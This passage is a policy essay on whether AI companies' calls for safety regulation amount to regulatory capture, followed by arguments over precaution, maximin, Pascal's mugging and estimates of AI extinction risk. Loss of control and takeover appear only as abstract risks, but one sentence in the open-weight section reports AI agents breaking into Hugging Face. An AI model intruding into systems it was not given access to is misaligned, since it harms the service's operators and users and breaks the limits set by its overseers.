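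The charge reached the White House in 2025. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the regulation is for the people's benefit or the incumbent's. In May, David Sacks said on the podcast he co-hosts that loss of control and widespread job loss were "legitimate things to worry about" but that Anthropic was exaggerating them because it had an agenda, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

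In October 2025, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on "appropriate fear" of AI, Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The White House had wanted a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Anthropic had opposed as "too blunt". Axios' *New AI battle* raised the question of hypocrisy on both sides, since Sacks and some of his colleagues came from Silicon Valley money and Anthropic was raising billions to build the technology it said people should fear.

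In August 2026 Sacks attacked the idea of a new body to test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and Freedom Bunker quotes him predicting that the queue would let China win and become "pure regulatory capture". A queue would delay Anthropic too, so the objection is about competition, rather than just slowness, only if some companies can afford to wait longer than others. Some can, because Anthropic has revenue to cover its expenses while it waits, whereas a startup living on a year's cash does not.

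Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV*, answers that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation and that licensing need not lead to capture. Passenger aircraft offer some evidence for both Kahn's view and Sacks's. Flying is extremely safe, but two companies make nearly all the large jets, partly because of certification.

Kahn also describes the closest thing to direct evidence of a plan. The investor Gavin Baker said several people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks noted that Amodei had not addressed it himself. The claim is hearsay, and even if Amodei said it, a prediction about how powerful AI will become is not a plan to shape regulation in Anthropic's favor.

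### Musk's pause letter and xAI

Elon Musk is a better case for the critics than any of the people Sacks accuses. He incorporated the AI company xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, and later that month he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. The pause would have held back OpenAI, the company Musk most wanted to beat, without hurting xAI, which had no model yet. He announced xAI in July and released its first model, Grok, in November, so the pause would have covered most of the time he needed to release a model.

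This is little evidence of the motives of the letter's other signatories, most of whom were not launching AI companies. The Future of Life Institute could have wanted Musk's name for the publicity while Musk wanted the pause to help xAI, just as the Baptists and the bootleggers wanted the same law for different reasons.

But Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, long before he had a company to protect. In August 2024 he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, a safety bill that many of his competitors opposed. By then xAI was training large models in Memphis and could expect the bill to cover it, so this time he was backing restraints on his own company too. His support for Amodei in September 2026 is weaker evidence. He posted that "Dario is right", and Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reports that he reshared his own warning from 2023. Outlook India's *Why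 AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he endorsed no particular policy, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development.

### What the companies lobbied for

Lobbying is a better test of this charge than speeches, because a company that wants rules to keep out competitors has to lobby for them while legislators are writing the law.

OpenAI's record in Europe does not fit the simplest version of the charge. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. In a 2022 paper for European officials, OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The high-risk label would have brought strict duties. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply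 with the law, but he took this back within days.

A company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors should have wanted strict regulation. The episode better fits a broader version of the charge, in which OpenAI likes regulation in general and wants to choose the details. It also fits ordinary hypocrisy. In OpenAI's favour, the company wrote that same month that projects below a significant level of capability, including open-source ones, should not need licences or audits, which one would not expect from a company trying to stop startups.

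American state bills provide more evidence because several companies had to take a position on them. The bills measure a model's size by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used to train it.

| Bill | Who it covers | In favour | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Models that took over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train | Hinton, Bengio, Musk; Anthropic cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen's firm | Governor vetoed it |
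| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers that use over 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Anthropic | Technology trade groups; OpenAI wanted federal or European compliance to count instead | Law |
| New York RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | Developers of models over 10²⁶ FLOP, with revenue above $500 million | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the signed version | The political fund Leading the Future campaigned against its sponsor | Law |

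SB 1047 is the hardest of these cases for the critics to explain. It would have required safety plans and outside audits of the largest developers, and its thresholds would have exempted nearly every startup. If the capture theory were right, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have supported the bill, but they opposed it. So did the investors who speak for startups, the supposed victims of capture.

Anthropic fits the charge somewhat better, because it supported more of these laws than its competitors did and already does much of what they require. This is consistent with Salop and Scheffman's account of how firms can gain by raising their rivals' costs. But even Anthropic was lukewarm about SB 1047, and it initially asked legislators to limit the state's power to act against companies that had not yet caused harm. In 2025 Clark made the same argument as Sacks when he complained that an early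 version of the RAISE Act might expose smaller companies to large fines for technical violations. A sponsor replied that the bill did not apply to small companies.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares the state bills up to June 2026. It finds that the strictest bills failed and that modest ones requiring roughly what companies already do became law. The companies' influence fits Stigler's theory, but it weakened the rules, and weak rules that exempt small companies do not keep many competitors out. People worried about extinction therefore have more reason to object to this outcome than people worried about startups.

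The companies' political spending is also hard to reconcile with a single industry plan. Brockman and Andreessen's fund, Leading the Future, opposes state regulation of AI, but in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Brockman's funding also seems inconsistent with a memo he signed nine months later calling for limits on superintelligence. His allies might say that he wants one national standard instead of fifty state laws, while a cynic might say that he opposes actual state laws and prefers rules that do not exist yet.

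### The proposals of September and November 2026

Amodei's first essay on "pacing the frontier", of 12 September, proposed three steps. Frontier developers would admit outside evaluators; companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress; and the United States would seek an understanding with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his admission that some of the coordination between companies is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but a successful cartel also lets its members hold back without losing commercial advantage.

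Sacks answered "go ahead", in a reply that Townhall reproduced. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly on the most capable models, so they could slow down whenever they liked, without a cartel, an approval process, or evaluators to police "competitors who aren't even at the frontier". He added that they had selfish reasons to slow down, because they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers dislike unpredictable products.

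This is a good challenge, but it depends on the two companies being far ahead, which is doubtful. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and says the last one leads an index of coding agents. On another index, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI is only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

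The two halves of Sacks's argument are also hard to reconcile. If the other companies are too far behind to matter, Anthropic has nobody to shut out. If they are close, a company that slows down alone will lose customers to them, which is why the companies say they want a common rule. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman made this argument. Sacks could reply with a better argument, which he made in November, that the competitors Anthropic fears are well below the frontier and sell cheaper models that are good enough for most customers.

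The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) notes that Amodei's second essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. He proposed a law with five parts, and their costs would not all fall on the same companies:

| Part of the proposed law | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally | Smaller companies within the law's scope, because the work costs about the same at any size |
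| Tests by the government or bodies it licenses, with a power to block training, internal use or release | Companies with dangerous models, and those that cannot afford to wait |
| Evaluators inside each frontier developer, with access like an employee's | Smaller companies within the law's scope, and any company with valuable secrets |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help to build its successors | The leading companies |
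| Capability thresholds that a model may not pass without set safeguards | At first the leaders, who would have to develop the safeguards; later, anyone who could not afford them |

The waiting period does not look like a trap for small companies. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, and Freedom Bunker says this version covers only new models that advance the frontier. If a law used the same test, a company that was catching up would never have to wait, and Anthropic would lose time whenever it took the lead. Some of Anthropic's critics saw this and accused it of the opposite motive, though it could not have both motives at once. Hot Air reproduces a post claiming that Anthropic had fallen behind and wanted competitors "legally required to wait for them to catch up".

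The testing and evaluation rules are easier to abuse, because somebody has to decide who may test and what counts as a pass. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length without saying how to control the officials who would have power over it. He expects the incumbents to write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. That could happen even without bad faith, since a regulator would have to hire from the same small circle of experts as METR does.

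Two parts of Amodei's proposal fit poorly with the theory of regulatory capture. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would want compliance to shield it from lawsuits, and a single federal law to replace stricter state ones. Sacks had accused Amodei in September of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability". But in the November essay, as quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that compliance should not protect AI companies from liability and that states should be free to go further than the federal law in most areas. These concessions were easy to make in an essay, since Congress will write the bill. If Anthropic's lobbyists later accept a liability shield in exchange for votes, Sacks will have been right about liability.

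People who want a ban think Amodei's law would be too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that safety experts think the law would not stop the most dangerous advances. thezvi doubts that legislators could write a risk-assessment rule that a determined company could not game, and says that Anthropic itself has written one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and another that it actually follows. A requirement that companies can meet with paperwork does little for safety, but it is also unlikely to shut out startups, which can do the paperwork too.

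Altman and Brockman's OpenAI memo of the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, is much vaguer. They write that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power", and propose shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

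Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Better predictors have lower scores. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in twenty, on a geometric average, has a perplexity of 20. The score also depends on the test text and on how each model divides text into units, so companies would have to agree on both before comparing scores. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not specify where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

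In one respect, a ceiling on the best models is the opposite of a barrier to entry, since followers can keep improving until they reach it. It could still suit OpenAI, which already has hundreds of millions of users. If no company could sell a much more intelligent model, companies would compete more on price and access to customers, and they would avoid an expensive race. The effect depends mainly on the safeguards. The ceiling would help new companies if they could copy the safeguards cheaply, but it would protect the leaders if each safeguard took years to develop in secret.

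### Fixed costs and small custom models

The most specific dispute is over which models a federal law should cover. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks objected on the day of Amodei's second essay. He argued that leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times as much, so the rules would apply to developers of far less capable systems.

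By a rough calculation, training a model with 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can pay. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rents for about $2 an hour and does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ an hour, so the training would take about seven million chip-hours. At the same prices, 10²⁷ operations would cost $1.4 billion, which very few companies can pay. If the compute threshold were the only criterion, Sacks would be right that it reaches far below the frontier.

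The rules in Anthropic's published proposal would apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These conditions exempt the startup. The spending condition also covers laboratories that laws based only on revenue would miss, since a laboratory can raise billions and train dangerous models before it has sold anything.

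It is less clear whether the bills Anthropic promotes include the published conditions. Hot Air claims that sample legislation the company circulated in Congress defines frontier models by the 10²⁵ figure, and contrasts this with the 10²⁶ used in the California and New York laws. The passage does not mention financial conditions. The critics have found a serious discrepancy if the sample bill left those conditions out, but most of their objection disappears if it included them. Checking a copy of the bill would settle the question.

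Part of Sacks's argument still holds even with the conditions. If a company with $600 million in AI revenue trained a model for $14 million, it could afford a $10 million audit, which would take 1.7 per cent of its revenue, but the audit would raise the cost of the model by about 70 per cent. The company might well stop training small models and buy access to Anthropic's instead. Anthropic could answer that models of a given size become more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, every year as training methods improve. That is a reason to regulate such models if they have dangerous abilities, but testing for those abilities would be a more direct way to find out than counting the operations used in training.

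Sacks's other example, reported by VandeHei and Allen, is the growing number of small custom models inside ordinary businesses. A hospital might adapt a large model to read its own records. If a law counted the operations used to train the original model, the hospital could cross the compute threshold without doing much training itself. It would still be exempt under Anthropic's financial conditions. A large bank that spends more than $1 billion a year developing AI might not be, even if its model only answered questions about mortgages. Legislators could fix this by counting only the operations a business uses to adapt the model, or by leaving responsibility with the original developer unless the adaptation adds a dangerous ability.

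Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to write rules that slow down frontier developers and help smaller competitors. According to Kahn, he said in August that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as capture, while people elsewhere see it as a restraint on corporate power, and that which view is right depends on what the regulation contains. Hot Air quotes him saying in November that the rules Anthropic supports apply "entirely or disproportionately" to frontier companies, which allows for some rules that also apply to smaller ones. Lawfare reports that Amodei points to the $500 million revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act as protection for small companies, but that startups dispute how well this works. One plausible reason is that many startups build on models from the companies the laws cover, so they may pay some of the cost through higher prices.

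### Open-weight models

The conflict of interest is strongest over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mainly by selling access to models kept on their own computers. A free model of similar quality forces them to lower their prices or lose customers. Hot Air quotes an estimate that Chinese open-weight models cost as little as a thirtieth as much to run, and says that American companies depend on them so heavily that a congressional report urged the United States to build its own.

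Open-weight models also create a real safety problem. If Anthropic finds criminals using Claude to plan attacks, it can close their accounts or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people have copied it, and users can retrain a copy to remove its refusals. So a rule that seems reasonable for every developer, such as a duty to monitor misuse or to be able to shut a model down, can amount to a ban on open weights. California's legislators faced this problem with SB 1047. They limited its shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, which removed the threat to open models but left the copies that most needed the safeguard without it.

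The dispute is hard to settle by looking at motives, because a sincere safety campaigner and a cynical seller of closed models could propose the same rule. Opponents of restrictions have commercial interests too. Andreessen invests in companies that use open models. Nvidia sells chips to people who train or run open models, and in September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, where many people download them. OpenAI is not clearly on either side, since it released open-weight models in 2025.

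In reply to the complaint about concentrated power, Amodei accepts that AI tends to concentrate it, because powerful models need so much computing power. But he argues that open models are only a partial remedy, since people still need computers to train and run them. This argument holds for the largest models but is weaker for small models that run on an ordinary company's machines, the ones Sacks says he wants to protect.

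Safety advocates have long argued that downloadable models can be dangerous even when they are small, as VandeHei and Allen note. If Amodei exempts small models, as his financial conditions largely would, he leaves out a danger that people on his own side consider serious, but if he covers them, he does what LeCun and Sacks predicted. An honest person could defend either choice, so neither will persuade anyone who already distrusts him.

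His proposals on China deserve more suspicion than they have received. The National reports that he wants Congress to pass three bills tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on distillation, the training of a cheaper model on the answers of a more expensive one. He has a security argument for both, because he fears authoritarian states having powerful AI, and a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But Anthropic would also benefit unusually directly, since Chinese companies would struggle to train competing models and Anthropic could more easily charge for its own. The proposed audits, by comparison, would cost Anthropic money and would harm its competitors only if legislators wrote the exemptions badly.

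Evidence about the models themselves is more useful here than evidence about Amodei. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed that researchers measure the marginal risk of open models, meaning the harm people could do with them beyond what they could already do with closed models or a search engine. In July of that year the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which sells no models, reviewed the evidence and recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them. But the agency's review came before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and its conclusion may not hold for the models of 2026.

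A legislator who distrusts both camps could require open and closed models to take the same test for dangerous abilities, run by people who sell neither, and restrict the release of a model's weights only if it fails. Anthropic could then benefit from the restriction only if a competitor's model was shown to be dangerous. Nvidia and Andreessen would have to accept that some models are too dangerous to give away.

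## The defence from uncertainty and precaution

The advocates mostly fear AI systems that do not exist yet, and regulators cannot test a system for dangerous abilities until someone builds it, so no test can yet show whether the advocates are right. Their main defence is that people should prepare anyway. They argue that nobody can rule out a superintelligence escaping human control, that nobody could undo the result, and that the burden of preparing is small compared with what everyone would lose. They conclude that research and some restraint are reasonable, whether the people asking for them are honest scientists or are seeking money.

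### The case for acting before anyone knows

A 2016 editorial in *Nature* could not rule out the danger from AI and called for well-funded research to anticipate what the technology might bring, even if readers considered that Luddite.

That autumn Oren Etzioni presented a survey of AI researchers as evidence that few experts saw AI as a threat. He had asked them only when superintelligence would arrive, and he treated the most common answer, more than 25 years, as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied that by this logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. He and Dafoe worried that people might be unable to reverse the deployment of a machine more intelligent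 than those who set its objectives, so they argued that work on the problem had to begin well in advance.

They also recalled that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, called the prospect of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good warning against relying on experts who say something will never happen. But experts have also dismissed many ideas that came to nothing, and those cases are rarely retold.

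*Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2016) gave a more reserved version of the argument. Conitzer, a Duke University computer scientist who held a grant funded by Musk's donation, thought nobody could predict AI to the end of the century. Most of his own field had dismissed the research that led to deep learning, the method behind today's systems. After a talk by Bostrom, Moshe Vardi of Rice University said it was as if people had reacted to the discovery of DNA's structure by thinking only of ways to abuse it. Conitzer agreed that some current fears would turn out to be unfounded, but replied that there must also be risks nobody had noticed yet.

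Bengio gives the fullest statement of the defence in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a July 2024 essay that answers more than a dozen kinds of sceptic. He writes that nobody currently knows how to make an AGI behave as its developers intend, and that the sceptics who tell him not to worry cannot supply a method either. Because the stakes are so high, he wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". He adds that laws and treaties take years to put in place, while AGI could arrive at any time, so a government that waits for proof may start too late.

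A sceptic could fairly complain that nobody can produce strong evidence about a machine that does not exist. Bengio compares AI developers with drug companies before strict regulation, but a drug company has a drug to test. His standard makes more sense as a requirement for developers before they switch on a particular system than as one for sceptics in an argument.

The claim that preparation is cheap is true of research, which gets a tiny fraction of what technology companies spend on buildings and equipment. Researchers may disagree when the money comes out of their own budgets. Conitzer mentions a 2016 call to devote a tenth of AI research spending to the technology's effects on society, when funds were already tight. Stopping development for years would be a far greater sacrifice, because people would lose whatever AI could have done for them in the meantime.

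### Weak and strong precaution

A precautionary principle allows or requires action against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known versions among many. Under the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, "lack of full scientific certainty" about a serious or irreversible threat is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The Wingspread statement of 1998, by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, goes further. It calls for precautions even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

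The Rio version of the precautionary principle is enough to justify paying for AI safety research. The research is useful even if the fear of extinction is baseless, because businesses also want reliable models. Justifying a pause or a ban takes a stronger version, closer to Wingspread. The October 2025 call would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely, which puts the burden of proof on the developers. A critic can consistently accept the case for research and reject the prohibition.

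The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has attacked both kinds of precautionary principle. He finds the weak kind trivial because he thinks everyone already agrees that people need not wait for absolute proof. But officials did wait for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by then it was often too late to prevent the damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, says that opponents of AI regulation now use scientific uncertainty in the same way. It argues that even a danger whose existence scientists dispute could, in theory, require precautionary regulation.

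Sunstein makes a better argument against the strong kind in *Paralyzing Principle*. He accepts that governments can sensibly spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster, as they do with terrorism. But there are risks on every side, so someone who tried to guard against all of them could neither act nor refrain from acting. A ban on superintelligence might prevent extinction, but it might also prevent a cure for cancer, so a strong principle would forbid both the technology and the ban. Defenders reply that a sensible principle applies only to severe dangers, and that the harms on the two sides are seldom equal. That is a good reply for asbestos, but it doesn't settle the case of AI, because Andreessen and the advocates disagree about how the harms compare.

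Sunstein has also proposed versions of the precautionary principle that he thinks withstand his own criticism. If a harm would be irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends that they buy an "option", spending something now to stay able to prevent the harm later. Researchers at MIRI make this kind of request in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They would like a worldwide halt to frontier development, possibly for decades. Since the political will for that is missing, they ask governments above all to "preserve the option to halt" by preparing an "Off Switch". They concede that this carries its own risk, since someone might abuse the switch for authoritarian ends.

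The option to pause AI development later is useful only if governments use it in time. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects waiting and recommends conservative limits now, because nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies. In this argument uncertainty is a reason to stop, which is a much stronger claim than that it is a reason to stay able to stop.

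### Preparing for the worst case

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) supports special precautions against the worst case where a catastrophe is possible. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large a catastrophic loss is, even after they allow for its low probability. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Nobody can attach a probability to some dangers, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty.

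For that situation, decision theorists have a rule called maximin, which tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, borrows an illustration from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B is the sensible choice. If you knew that the chance of a bullet was one in ten million and that the slap was almost certain, you might well prefer A. Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he adapts from John Rawls:

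1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care relatively little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Extinction meets the third condition. The first is defensible too. Sunstein thinks nobody has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent.

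Sceptics used to have a strong case on the fourth. Floridi (2016), in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, agreed with Hawking that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, but said the same of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. He thought existing machines were no more a step towards real AI than climbing a tree is a step towards the moon. His evidence included a program that won a consolation prize in a 2015 conversation contest. A judge told it that a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. The program replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia.

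Chatbots now answer such questions easily. Floridi's other argument, that a computer has no understanding or mental life, may still be right, but Bengio replies that the danger depends on what a system can do. Hopster, a philosopher who defends precaution against climate change, observes that scholars of precaution all seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility to justify it. Floridi was right to apply that standard, but a threat that didn't meet it in 2016 could meet it now.

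The second condition is the hardest for the advocates to meet. Gardiner thought climate change met it because the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions. Sunstein finds this implausible, and says that eliminating AI's worst case would also mean losing "extraordinary gains". Funding research easily meets the condition because it gives up so little. A permanent ban does not meet it, unless one believes that no gain could make up for a risk of extinction. A temporary pause falls in between, since people go without the gains only while it lasts.

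Gardiner's conditions may be the wrong ones in any case. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that a single principle captures what cautious people do, and takes navigators' safety practices as a better guide. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Lara Buchak argues that risk aversion, rather than a lack of known probabilities, is the reason to concentrate on bad outcomes. Someone who knows the odds may still reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcomes without ignoring the rest. This suits AI better than maximin does, because few people are completely ignorant of the odds. Many would put the risk between 1 and 50 per cent but could not be more precise.

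Sunstein ends his 2024 essay with what he calls a "(mildly desperate) request for help" from decision theorists. But he does offer a rough method of asking how bad the worst case is compared with the others, and how much people would lose by avoiding it.

### The price of a year's delay

Andreessen's medical argument turns on how much a delay would reduce the risk, and the break-even point for a year's delay can be written as a formula. With 8 billion people alive and 60 million deaths a year, let *f* be the fraction of those deaths that advanced AI would prevent, and *r* the cut in the chance of extinction. The delay saves lives on balance when

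*r* × 8 billion > *f* × 60 million, or *r* > 0.75% × *f*.

Longer delays cost proportionally more. The table gives the cut in extinction risk, in percentage points, at which a delay breaks even.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 | 3.75 | 15 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 0.0075 | 0.0375 | 0.15 |

The most a delay can do is remove all the risk from AI. Suppose that risk is 5 per cent, the median answer in a survey that Bengio cites. If AI would prevent every death, a delay of more than about six years and eight months would do more harm than good, even if it made AI perfectly safe. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, the limit is about 67 years. On these figures a pause of a few years is fairly easy to defend, but anyone who expects as much from AI as the company heads do would find it hard to defend a ban lasting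 several decades. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

The calculation leaves out several things, and they do not all favour the same side:

- **Future generations.** Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. In "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper, Bostrom calculated that if these people count fully, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Anyone who accepts this can ignore the table.
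- **Rivals who do not stop.** If only the more careful developers pause, the risk may stay the same or even rise. MIRI's plan therefore depends on enforcement all over the world. The philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful about this than most. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because people will by then be able to see the danger in existing systems.
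- **Doubt that delay helps.** Even if safety researchers used the extra time well, chips would keep improving during a pause, so development could go faster once it resumed.
- **Age.** Most of the people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would kill children too. Counting years of life instead of lives therefore makes a delay look better, unless AI would also stop ageing.

Research requires money instead of time, so a much smaller reduction in risk would justify it. Suppose the world spends $2.5 billion a year on AI safety, the generous estimate for 2026, and that this lowers the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. The spending would then save 800,000 lives on average, at about $3,100 each, which is comparable to what the best malaria charities spend to save a life. American government agencies consider it worth spending more than $10 million to save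 a life. At $10 million a life, lowering the risk by one in 32 million would be enough to justify the spending. But nobody could tell whether a programme had achieved such a small reduction, so almost any project that claimed to reduce the risk of extinction would meet this standard.

### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a short dialogue that Bostrom published in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with a fantastic reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until, even multiplied by the tiny probability Pascal gives to the promise, it is worth more than the contents of the wallet. Pascal hands the wallet over. Critics say that warnings of extinction work the same way, because a large enough loss can justify any expense, even if its probability is tiny and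 made up.

Bengio answers a related objection, which compares the advocates' argument with Pascal's wager on the existence of God. He says that a risk of 5 per cent is far too large for the comparison to hold, and that the loss need not be infinite for people to take it seriously. The table supports his second point, since it counts only people alive today.

Some of the advocates' other arguments are more open to the charge that they are bids for research money. In 2013 Bostrom suggested that, given how many people might live in the future, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could be worth far more than a billion lives. A donor who took this literally would find it hard to refuse any grant application that claimed to reduce the risk even slightly.

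Bengio's answer also doesn't settle what a donor should do, because that depends on how much one more grant would lower the risk. The reduction may be tiny even if the total risk is 5 per cent. Defenders sometimes reply that a single vote also has almost no chance of deciding an election, yet nobody calls voters victims of Pascal's mugging. That is fair, but voters know that votes decide elections, and donors have no comparable record of research preventing extinctions.

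### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attacked the 5 per cent figure and every estimate like it in "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", published in July 2024. They argued that insurers can estimate risk from past accidents, but AI has caused no extinctions to count. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physical laws, but there are no comparable laws for AI and the societies that use it. That leaves only personal judgment, which they regard as guesswork expressed as a number.

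In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on ordinary political and economic questions, put it at 0.38 per cent, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. If AI would prevent every death, a 3 per cent risk could justify delaying it by at most four years, and a 0.38 per cent risk by about six months.

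Bengio concedes that nobody has models of AI like those scientists use for the climate, and he trusts polls of experts about as much as economists' long-term predictions. He does not think such polls should drive policy on their own, but he thinks one can reason about the danger without numbers. In his view, superintelligence is plausible and could acquire dangerous goals in several ways, the simplest being that a human gives them to it.

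When people do need a number, Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests averaging the expected loss over a range of probabilities, for example from a poll of experts. The highest estimates strongly affect such an average. If nine experts say 0.1 per cent and a tenth says 50, the average is about 5 per cent, although the median is still 0.1. Averaging is correct for someone who trusts all ten equally, but the result depends heavily on who takes part in the poll, and institutes that attract believers in the risk can easily supply an expert who says 50.

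Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. Safety research meets this standard but a long pause does not, so advocates who accepted their objection could still make much the same demands as they could under the weak precautionary principle.

The advocates can reply that a government that lets development continue is also guessing that the risk is low enough. This is true, but it doesn't improve anyone's estimate of the risk. Sunstein points out that one can infer probabilities from anyone's choices, even those his Labradors make about cars and strange noises, but that this doesn't make it rational to act on those probabilities.

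### The dangers of waiting

In 2004 Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, proposed a reversal of the precautionary principle. Under his "proactionary principle", people should be free to innovate, and anyone who wants a restriction has to account for the harm it would do, including the opportunities it would destroy. The second demand is reasonable, and the calculation above is an attempt to meet it. The presumption in favour of innovation is more doubtful here. It works well for technologies whose mistakes people can correct, but if the advocates are right, humanity might not recover from the first serious mistake with superintelligence.

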